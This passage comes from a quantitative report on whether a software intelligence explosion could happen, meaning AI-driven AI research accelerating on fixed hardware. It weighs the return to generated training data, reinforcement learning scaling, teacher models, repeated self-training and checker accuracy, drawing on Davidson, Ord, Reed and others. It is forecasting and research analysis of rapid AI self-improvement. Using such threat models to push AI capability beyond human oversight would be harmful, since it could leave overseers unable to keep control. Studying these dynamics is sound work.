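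Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better ratio of data to parameters | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Someone who always trained with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20× from all the changes. So a lab that kept using the Transformer while buying more chips would have seen its measured efficiency relative to the LSTM rise every year without inventing anything. The same series of models could show no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

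The total is very uncertain, because the LSTM curve extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×.

The reconstruction leaves 6.5× of the 22,000× unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible explanation, along with tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens), errors in their slopes and many small inventions they didn't study. They ran no experiments with different datasets, and they measured how well models predict text, which isn't comparable between datasets. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a coauthor stressed that the paper covers inventions only up to the first half of 2023, so it excludes later gains from reinforcement learning. The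 paper therefore doesn't estimate how much generated reasoning data has contributed.

But the paper does show that growth in hardware can be part of what people read as progress in ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using numbers from an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to the Transformer.

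### What changes when hardware stops growing

Generated data has the same problem, which is the best reason to give it a separate term even if S already includes it. Labs have been generating more data partly because they have more chips. In a software intelligence explosion they would have only the chips they already had, so a past growth rate would reflect growth in an input that had since stopped growing.

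The law for data quality gives the size of the effect. It was

(dQ/dt)/Q = κ · Q^(−ψ) · (S·G)^μ

If everything grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is constant, so the right-hand side must be too. The fall in Q^(−ψ) then has to cancel the rise in (S·G)^μ, which means that

growth of Q = (μ/ψ) · (growth of S + growth of G)

As an illustration, let S grow by 1 OOM a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Let G grow by 0.6, close to the 4.1× annual growth in training budgets that Gundlach and colleagues cite, on the assumption that generation keeps a constant share of compute. With μ/ψ at 0.3, data quality grows by

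0.3 · (1 + 0.6) = 0.48 OOM a year

Of this, 0.3 comes from better software and 0.18 from more hardware. The remaining 0.52 OOM of software progress comes from algorithms.

If hardware stopped growing, the loss would eventually be more than 0.18, because slower growth in S also slows the improvement of the teachers, which further slows improvement in data quality. If algorithms kept improving at 0.52 OOM a year, growth in S would settle at 0.52/(1 − 0.3), or 0.74 OOM a year, a quarter less than before. The slowdown would take time to appear because the existing level of G would still be available.

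The correction also affects r. Suppose research effort grew by 0.8 OOM a year over the same period. A modeller who fits one return to all software progress gets 1/0.8, or 1.25, close to Forethought's median. The return to algorithms alone is 0.52/0.8, or 0.65. Three ways of using these numbers give very different forecasts:

| Method | Return on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Use the single fitted return | 1.25 |
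| Add the data return to it | 1.25 + 0.30 = 1.55 |
| Separate the two returns first | 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95 |

The second method double-counts generated data. The first, which the relabelling argument supports, is also wrong. It predicts acceleration, whereas the third predicts a slow fade. In the past, the input to data generation, S · G, grew by 1.6 OOM a year, twice as fast as research effort, so data contributed 0.48/0.8, or 0.6, to the fitted return. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, both inputs grow only as fast as S, and data contributes 0.3. Hardware growth accounts for three quarters of the difference, and the rest comes from S having grown faster than research effort.

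A single r is reliable only if the two inputs grew at the same rate. If research effort had grown by more than 1.6 OOM a year, the single r would have been too low instead. The example doesn't show which error is more likely in practice, because nobody has published figures for the growth of G.

Forethought's Tom Davidson describes a similar correction for algorithms. He suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. He calls this a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck. In the example, halving only the return to algorithms would lower the total from 0.95 to about 0.63.

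However, using that correction to cut Forethought's median from 1.2 to 0.6 could count much of the same adjustment twice, because the derivation of 1.2 already includes a factor of 9/16 to allow for a fixed scale of hardware. The factor comes from two estimates for image recognition, one in which efficiency doubled every 9 months and another, for a fixed level of capability, in which it doubled every 16 months. Forethought introduced it because researchers with more hardware can find algorithms that work only at the new scale, while Davidson's later remark is about algorithms that help more as training runs grow. These two effects overlap, though they aren't identical.

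*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the input to algorithmic progress. It forecasts AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and concludes that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. Its assumption about experiment compute rules out a software intelligence explosion. Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each new scale makes different algorithms useful, an explosion that begins with much larger training runs might have more room for improvement than progress at past scales suggests.

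Improvements in data might depend less on scale than improvements in algorithms do. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved without much growth in training compute in the year or so before February 2026, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. It also raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion driven by better reinforcement learning environments. But the compute used to generate data can grow even when training compute doesn't. If labs were using many more chips to write and check training data during that year, the improvement still depended on hardware growth, and a fixed stock of chips would slow it down.

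## How much does extra generation compute improve the next model?

Published experiments give only indirect evidence about μ/ψ, the return to data generation. They vary the length of a reinforcement learning run, the number of traces, the teacher model that generates the traces, or the number of training rounds.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance depends on compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

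pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only brought the model to it sooner:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
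| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rises from 52% to 61% | No improvement |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Rises | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Rises | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Rises a lot | Passes the small model with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update | About the same | Faster |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the same total number of attempts | No change | No change |

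These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, and most of the differences were in speed. The compute in these curves includes generating attempts and updating weights, so it is G plus part of T.

A ceiling is hard to detect before a run gets near it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. To the first 200 steps of each run, they fitted the S-curve and a straight line on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight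 line, but the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

Some levelling off could come from the measure, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this limit by rating game-playing agents on an Elo scale. It found that ratings rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and that the trend predicted results at up to 100 times more compute. But the best recipe of Khatri and colleagues had a ceiling of 61%, well below 100%.

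Better checking may raise such a ceiling. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a checker model to give feedback on another model's attempts. Training with this feedback improved the other model 30% beyond the point where ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping, and that model kept the gain when it later worked without the checker.

### Converting the gains into training compute

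A takeoff model needs these gains in units of effective compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) extends the comparison of o1's two charts to later models. A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3. Ord therefore estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 3-fold.

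Ord also treats 1,000 times more inference as equivalent to 100 times more pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would then take 1,000,000 times more compute. Since 100 is the cube root of a million, effective compute would rise with the cube root of reinforcement learning compute. In the one-off multiplier, this means m = 3, so each doubling of reinforcement learning compute would raise effective compute by about 26%.

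Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much compute a lab already uses for reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds 9% to total training compute and, at Ord's rate, multiplies effective compute by 2.2. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase still multiplies effective compute by 2.2, but it multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period when labs could scale up reinforcement learning with little added total compute was nearly over.

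The exchange rate is based on few data points. OpenAI's models differ in other ways besides reinforcement learning compute, and Ord infers that this compute increased tenfold from o3 to GPT-5 partly because that would fit the pattern.

The first reasoning models gained much more per unit of compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their scores, then calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times more compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, but the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute.

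OpenAI introduced a new training method, trained on new reasoning traces and let the model think for longer, all at once, so this tenfold gain doesn't isolate the return to generated data. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to its predecessor. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which would make training equivalent to roughly 3.2 times more compute. Even without extended thinking, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord attributes most of the initial gain to longer thinking.

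The multiplier also can't describe a lab's first use of reasoning traces, because the earlier amount of generation, G0, was close to zero. Later progress suggests that the gain was more than a one-time jump. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Labs also improved their methods and let models think for longer during this period, so generated data can't account for all of the gain.

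### More traces and stricter filters

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide generation between more attempts per problem and more rounds of updates. They tried from 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem. The best number rose with the total compute budget but stopped rising at about 512 on easy problems and lower on hard ones, where many extra attempts go to problems the model never solves. A lab with more compute also needs more problems, because with 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at about 256. With that smaller set, 512 attempts led to overfitting, where a model improves on its training problems but gets worse on others.

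With stored datasets, new answers to old questions can work about as well as new questions. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments, most of which involved fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples and averaging its scores on eight tests. The average was 35.0% with one answer per science question, 35.8% with 4 answers per question and correspondingly fewer questions, and 36.2% with 16. These differences are small, given standard errors of about half a point. A lab that runs short of questions can evidently sample many answers to each.

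Filtering generated answers did not help in a test by Guha and colleagues, who generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and kept half of them for training. The average score was 41.6% when they chose the half at random and 40.0% when they used a GPT model as the checker. Training on all the answers gave 41.9%. In this test, generating twice as many answers and filtering out half therefore did not improve the student model. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were probably good enough that the student could learn even from the rejected ones. Filtering may matter more for a weaker model that learns from its own answers.

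*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) also found a small gain from selection. A teacher model wrote five answers to each instruction, and a scoring model picked the best. Training on the picked answers took five times as much generation as training on one ordinary answer per instruction, and raised two students' average scores by between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

More examples help over a wide range. The final OpenThoughts dataset had 1.2 million examples, 38 times as many as the test datasets of 31,600. The model trained on it averaged 63% on the same eight tests, compared with about 44% for the best test datasets, although each of those covered only one subject and the final one covered three. Self-generated data can stop helping much sooner. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), performance improved clearly between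 5,000 and 20,000 examples, then levelled off, and on two tests it fell at 40,000. The paper attributes this to repetition and the checker's mistakes. Its default method makes 8 attempts at each question and checks each attempt 16 times, or 128 checks per question.

Cutting reasoning traces short is a poor way to save compute. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to operate websites using a teacher model's traces, and the student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks. Removing the teacher's reasoning from the traces lowered this to 33.6%, but cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters lowered it further, to 31.0%. The student apparently learned to stop reasoning partway through. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget didn't make its visible traces longer, so the student may not benefit from extra generation compute.

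### Stronger teachers

The data-quality law multiplies G by S, which assumes that a better teacher has the same effect as more chips. Several studies cast doubt on this. Guha and colleagues found that students taught by QwQ-32B outscored those taught by DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 points with mathematics data. Yet R1 itself scores higher than QwQ-32B on several of their tests, including by 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, and the two models use similar amounts of compute per token.

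Older evidence supports this. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) found no strong linear relationship between how well models solve problems and how well they generate training data. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) suggests that a teacher's usefulness depends partly on how well its reasoning traces suit the student. R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. A trace can be too advanced or too unfamiliar for the student to learn from.

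Gains from using a stronger teacher model can also level off early. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 200 models to compare text generated by Llama models of three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found a similar limit when models rephrased existing text. However, stronger students gained more from the rephrased text, and a model could improve by training on its own rephrasing.

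Large teachers compare even worse when generation compute is held equal. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) gave Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters the same generation budget, so the smaller one could write about three times as many solutions. Students trained on the smaller model's data performed better, even when the student was the 27-billion-parameter model. Progress that reduces the compute needed to run a good teacher should therefore raise the amount of useful data per FLOP more reliably than progress that makes the teacher larger.

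These studies don't rule out a positive μ. They mostly compare models of different sizes or from different companies, whereas the data loop requires each new model to be a better teacher than its predecessor while using a similar amount of compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closer to testing this. They trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on generated reasoning traces, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The main comparison covered 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. For each run, they measured how many points the model gained per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. A 1-billion-parameter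 language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across versions pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

So a better starting model gained more from the same additional compute. But the same model both wrote the attempts and learned from them, so the steeper slope could come from better data, better learning or both. The slope is also measured in percentage points, and on an S-shaped curve a weak model near the bottom gains few points even if its underlying ability improves as fast as a stronger model's. Shen and colleagues saw the reverse on easy puzzles, where strong models were near the top of the curve and had little left to gain.

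### Round after round

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop in which one model writes problems, checks its own data and guides a student, then absorbs the student's improvements. A stronger teacher should write better problems, let fewer mistakes through and guide the student more accurately, all of which could help the next round. These are good reasons to expect a positive μ, but later rounds also have fewer easy improvements left to find.

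Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested two rounds of self-training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each task, the model saw examples of a change to some text, such as a new date format, and wrote a short program to reproduce it. An exact checker ran each program on further examples. In each round the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained its successor on the programs that worked. The score is the share of tasks for which at least one of eight programs was right.

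*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) used a similar method to train models to repair structured workflows. Each test has only 32 or 48 tasks, and one model had just 16 training examples in the first round.

| Experiment | Gain in round 1 (points) | Gain in round 2 (points) | Gain in round 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 7.2 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 5.1 | 2.8 | Not tested |
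| Workflow repair, first model | 23 | 28, on a different measure | 4 |
| Workflow repair, second model | 53 | 6 | Not tested |

Strozzi's figures are averages over four independent training runs, and in all four the second gain was smaller than the first. Gains in workflow repair also eventually shrank, though the first model improved strongly in its second round. A third model solved every task after one round, so the test couldn't measure any further improvement.

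Strozzi's other measurements help explain the slowdown. On the easier tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the original model's score from 46% to 68%, but raised the score of the model after two rounds from 53% to 61.5%. Training had made successful programs more common but had also made the attempts more alike, so extra sampling found fewer new solutions. In the repeated-rounds equation, this is a fall in the amplification a. If scores rise evenly with each doubling of attempts, two rounds of training improved the score at 8 attempts about as much as doubling the number of attempts would have.

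Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that it usually lowered the share of problems a model could solve in 1,024 attempts, but on a planning task this share rose from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiments, training sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong ones. Strozzi warns that the result may depend on the training method, which rewards only solutions the model already finds and doesn't encourage exploration.

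These results don't settle whether later teachers produce more useful data per FLOP, because each round also changes the student and leaves it fewer unsolved tasks. Training identical copies of the original student on datasets that each round's model generated with equal compute would isolate the teacher's effect, but none of these studies did this.

### Why one curve doesn't give the return

Nobody has published an estimate of μ or ψ, and a curve from a single training run can't supply one. As the run continues, the data gets harder to improve and the model that generates it gets better. The curve shows only the net effect. With algorithms and chips held constant, the data-quality law implies that, over a long run,

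Q ∝ time^(1/(ψ−μ))

so the curve reveals the difference between ψ and μ, whereas the test for acceleration needs their ratio. If Ord's cube root described such a run, ψ − μ would be 3. Training methods that doubled the exponent to two thirds would make it 1.5. The next table, which is this report's own calculation, shows how much this leaves open. The totals add an illustrative return of 0.7 from algorithms, and a total above 1 means acceleration.

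| μ | Data return at Ord's rate | Total | Data return at twice Ord's exponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

Every row with the same exponent produces the same long-run curve, including the row with no data loop. A μ above 1 would mean that doubling the generation chips more than doubles the speed of improvement, which seems unlikely. If μ is at most 1, the data return is at most about 0.25 at Ord's rate and 0.40 with a doubled exponent.

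This assumes that the extra compute came from longer runs. If it came from using more chips for the same length of time, Ord's rate would imply a data return of 0.25 for any μ above zero. OpenAI's charts don't show which it was. The charts also compare models whose algorithms probably improved along with their data, in which case the return to data alone would be lower.

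## What could slow or stop the data loop?

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often argue that data would stall it. They say that useful data will run out, that AI systems can't make better data than the best human experts, or that nobody will be able to check the data. These objections change different parts of the law for data quality, and their effects on a forecast range from a short delay to no explosion.

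The next table applies three kinds of limit to the earlier example, in which algorithms have a return of 0.7 and data has a return of 0.4. Growth accelerates in that example because the returns add up to more than 1. The calculation is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Limit on data | First doubling of S (days) | Tenth doubling (days) | First five in total | All ten in total |
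|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 22 | 140 | 258 |
| Every improvement takes 50% longer (κ falls by a third) | 34 | 27 | 165 | 308 |
| Difficulty rises faster (ψ goes from 1 to 1.6) | 31 | 36 | 159 | 334 |
| Data stops improving once it is twice as good | 30 | 170 | 198 | 782 |

A lower κ slows growth, so every doubling takes longer than it otherwise would, but each is still shorter than the one before. A higher ψ affects whether growth accelerates, because it cuts the return to data to 0.25 and the total return to 0.95. If data quality is capped, only algorithms improve once the data reaches the cap, and each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last.

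The higher ψ causes a smaller slowdown than the lower κ over the first five doublings, but only the higher ψ ends acceleration. The size of an early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion will continue.

### Above the best human data

Tom Davidson's September 2026 analysis for Forethought is the most detailed argument that data would only slow things down. It deals separately with quantity (more data like the data a lab already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage.

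Davidson doesn't expect quantity to matter much during a software intelligence explosion. Better software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. A lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't train on vastly more data anyway. (He treats the possible halving of r when training compute is fixed as a compute problem.)

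Davidson worries more about the quality of the data, because labs have so far relied on human work to improve it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Davidson uses the term human-quality ceiling for the best data that a lab can easily get this way. To get past that ceiling, AI systems have to make better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by designing tasks that teach them to write better software than any that exists.

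He thinks this is possible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already build training environments for tasks they can't do themselves, and a successful attempt at such a task is above the ceiling. But progress would be slower without the stock of human work to draw on.

In Davidson's example, an intelligence explosion takes four months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes every step take 50% longer, the two steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if all the data problems he considers made the explosion take more than twice as long.

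In the two-loop example, a handicap on data alone has a smaller effect than this, because algorithms keep improving at their own pace. When data takes 50% longer to improve, each doubling of S takes 13% longer at first and eventually 22% longer. Data would have to take 2.25 times as long to improve for each doubling to eventually take 50% longer.

### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Davidson's conclusion depends on the lack of human data being an equal handicap at each step. He argues that once AI has passed the ceiling, neither the next improvement nor the one after it can draw on human data, so both become harder by about the same amount.

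In his example, the handicap could grow almost fourfold from the first step to the second without ending acceleration, because the second step would normally take a quarter as long. If the first step took 1.5 times its normal four months and the second took six times its normal one month, both would last six months, and progress would no longer be accelerating.

Most forecasts leave much less room for the handicap to grow. At the median settings of Forethought's simulation, each doubling of software at first takes about 3.4% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by more than about 3.5% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. A small increase per doubling can therefore undermine the argument about equal handicaps when an explosion is only just accelerating, even if the argument is safe for a very fast one.

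The handicap may grow somewhat, at least for a while, because AI won't pass the best human data in every skill at once. It might do so in programming long before choosing research projects. As AI passes the best human data in more skills, that data helps with a smaller share of the work, so the average handicap rises until human data no longer helps with any skill. Davidson's argument applies fully only after that, which could be late in an explosion that lasts less than a year.

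The ceiling could also have the opposite effect. In a footnote, Forethought considers the possibility that data gets steadily harder to improve as AI approaches the ceiling, and that this extra difficulty stops growing once AI passes the ceiling. In that case, past progress would already include a small slowdown every year, and removing it would raise r.

For instance, suppose ψ was 1.6 while labs approached the ceiling and falls to 1 beyond it. A forecast based on the earlier period would use a data return of 0.25 and a total of 0.95, and so predict a fizzle, but the true total beyond the ceiling would be 1.1. Davidson leans towards expecting a sudden change, because extracting data from people is quite different from constructing it from scratch. He also notes that data has been nearing the ceiling in many areas for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he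 finds plausible, the effect is probably small.

### Techniques nobody has written about

Current models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that involve it. If AI systems invent its replacement, no such collection will exist for the new architecture. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. AI might match human researchers on methods it learned from people but fall behind them on methods it invents.

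Adding one AI-written paper to the next training set wouldn't solve this, because current models need far more examples than people do. They learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. The lab could generate many varied examples of the new technique, but that takes compute. It could also avoid techniques that are hard to teach, but it would then give up some promising ideas.

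Davidson argues that each new paradigm arrives without a body of writing, so the tax slows every step without preventing acceleration. Whether that follows depends on how hard it is to replace data that has gone out of date. Suppose that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes the existing data 0.2% less useful. This report's two-loop equations then give two possible outcomes:

- If replacement data is as easy to make as the old data was at the same quality, the condition for acceleration doesn't change. Each doubling of S eventually takes about 17% longer than it would have without the tax.
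- If the lab has already used up the easy ways to improve data, and they don't become available again for the new technique, a fifth of the return to algorithms is lost. The total is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.96, so growth fades.

The first case seems closer to the truth for introductory material. A new technique needs basic explanations and simple worked examples, and a capable model can write those quickly. The answer is less clear for knowledge gained through long experience, such as which kinds of experiment tend to mislead. People spent years building up that knowledge for the Transformer, and labs got the written part of it with little effort.

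Davidson expects the tax to disappear late in the explosion, when AI learns from as few examples as people do. AI could then become better than people at adopting new methods, since thousands of copies can practise in parallel. A reader of the analysis asked whether acceleration could begin before then. The reader argued that good research judgement may require learning from few examples, because it has to keep up as the field advances. If so, the loop from data to research would still be weak when it is supposed to start the explosion.

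### Skills with no data to learn from

Some skills have hardly any suitable data to start from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that labs lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet is full of writing about negotiating, running a company or winning an election, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text that programmers write is the work itself.

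Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because a lab can't tell from a simulated negotiation whether it resembles a real one. For products and services, the information may not exist until customers choose what to buy. Reed therefore expects AI to need years of use in the real economy before it reaches superhuman ability across most fields.

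This argument is mainly about general superintelligence, and a lab could have a software intelligence explosion without it. The data loop could still slow if AI research itself is one of the skills with too little data, and Reed told Transformer that it is. Research includes judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, labs would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

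In the two-loop example, a shortage like this could keep b, the fraction of the gain from better data that carries over to research, below the 0.64 needed for acceleration.

Davidson partly agrees. He thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is little data on research judgement and reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly. But he expects this problem to shrink after automation, because the work that AI needs to learn will then take place inside the company. The company can study each failure, write better demonstrations and build tests for the missing skill.

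Even with access, the data takes a lot of compute to produce. To know whether a model chose a good experiment, the lab may have to run it. A training example for research judgement therefore takes far more compute than a mathematics solution, and this takes chips from the other half of the loop. Some of this compute may not be extra, because the lab would run many of those experiments anyway and can keep the records.

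For jobs outside the lab, Davidson relies on better learning algorithms instead of better simulations. A learning algorithm that works on one kind of problem often works on others, even though the trained model doesn't. For example, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, used the same method to learn both chess and Go. If AI develops a method that learns as efficiently as people do, it won't need much real-world data. In Davidson's example, 1,000 people in each job record their work for four months, which gives the AI over 300 years of experience. Reed replies that a lab can't judge which general learning method is best without testing on varied real problems.

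### Experts and purchased data

Generating data also takes human expertise as well as chips. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that expertise is the main constraint on this work. To build environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire. Recordings of experts at work are mostly too unstructured for current methods. He said that trying to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

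In May 2026 the researcher Herbie Bradley suggested representing such limits in takeoff models by separating data from algorithms and treating spending on data as its own input. Davidson also credits him with the division into quantity, quality and coverage. Bradley doubts that language models can simulate the world, and Reed quotes his warning against modelling labs "as a black box separate from the world".

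Bradley's input is not the same as generation compute (G). It pays for data from outside the lab, which more chips may not be able to replace. The following version of the data-quality law, which is this report's own, includes both:

(dQ/dt)/Q = κ · Q^(−ψ) · [(S·G)^(1−ω) · D^ω]^μ

D is the outside input, such as expert work or purchased records, and ω (omega) is its weight. If D grows much more slowly than software during an explosion, the return to data falls from μ/ψ to (1 − ω) · μ/ψ. In the example, when ω is a quarter, the return to data falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the total falls to exactly 1. If ω is any larger, growth no longer accelerates.

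Money can't easily fix this in a few months. A lab might be able to double its budget overnight, but not the number of leading experts. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years. A modeller who attributes the resulting progress to generation alone would overestimate μ/ψ, as would one who ignores the growth in G.

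Automated researchers should eventually be able to take over the experts' work of designing environments, such as a good test of a successor's programming, because it is a cognitive task. ω would then fall towards zero for that task. Davidson also points out that people would still be available to help for much of the explosion. Automation helps less with records of the outside world, because an AI system can't deduce how a particular factory runs.

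In comments on an Epoch AI newsletter, a reader argued that by the time AI can automate research, labs will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work, so the easy improvements may be gone. The reader considers this one of the main reasons not to expect an explosion on fixed hardware. In the equation, a high starting value of Q slows growth at first but doesn't change the exponents, so it delays acceleration without ruling it out. The objection is decisive only if each further improvement also gets harder at a faster rate than before.

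### When answers are hard to check

Most of the replies so far assume that the lab can recognise good data. If it can't, generating more data may not help. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its single best guess was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. Using an exact check to pick the best of 50 candidates raised that share to 60.4%. When the model instead picked the one of the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability, the share was 19.2%.

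Training can work even with an imperfect checker. Feng and colleagues proved, for a simple task with two possible labels and unlimited data, that training works if the checker accepts more right answers than wrong ones. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model has to be right more than 18% of the time. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 81% of the accepted answers are wrong. For training to work at that level, a checker that still accepts 90% of right answers would have to accept fewer than 5% of wrong ones.

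Harder problems therefore need better checkers. The checker can be less accurate when wrong answers differ from each other, because the student then has no single error to learn. Filtering can also work gradually. If each successor reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on, the share of right answers in this example rises from 5% to 19% after one round, 52% after two and 83% after three.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. They define J as the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their theoretical model, training leads to right answers whenever J is above zero, except on problems that the language model never solves. The checker's mistakes then only slow training. When J is below zero, training makes the language model worse. They tested this by adding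 artificial errors to the checks while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. As predicted, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at J = 0.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys do lasting damage, so unreliable checks could limit more than the growth rate. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked one of those datasets and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on wrong answers gave 8 to 10% lower accuracy than training on right ones, and was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the requested format.

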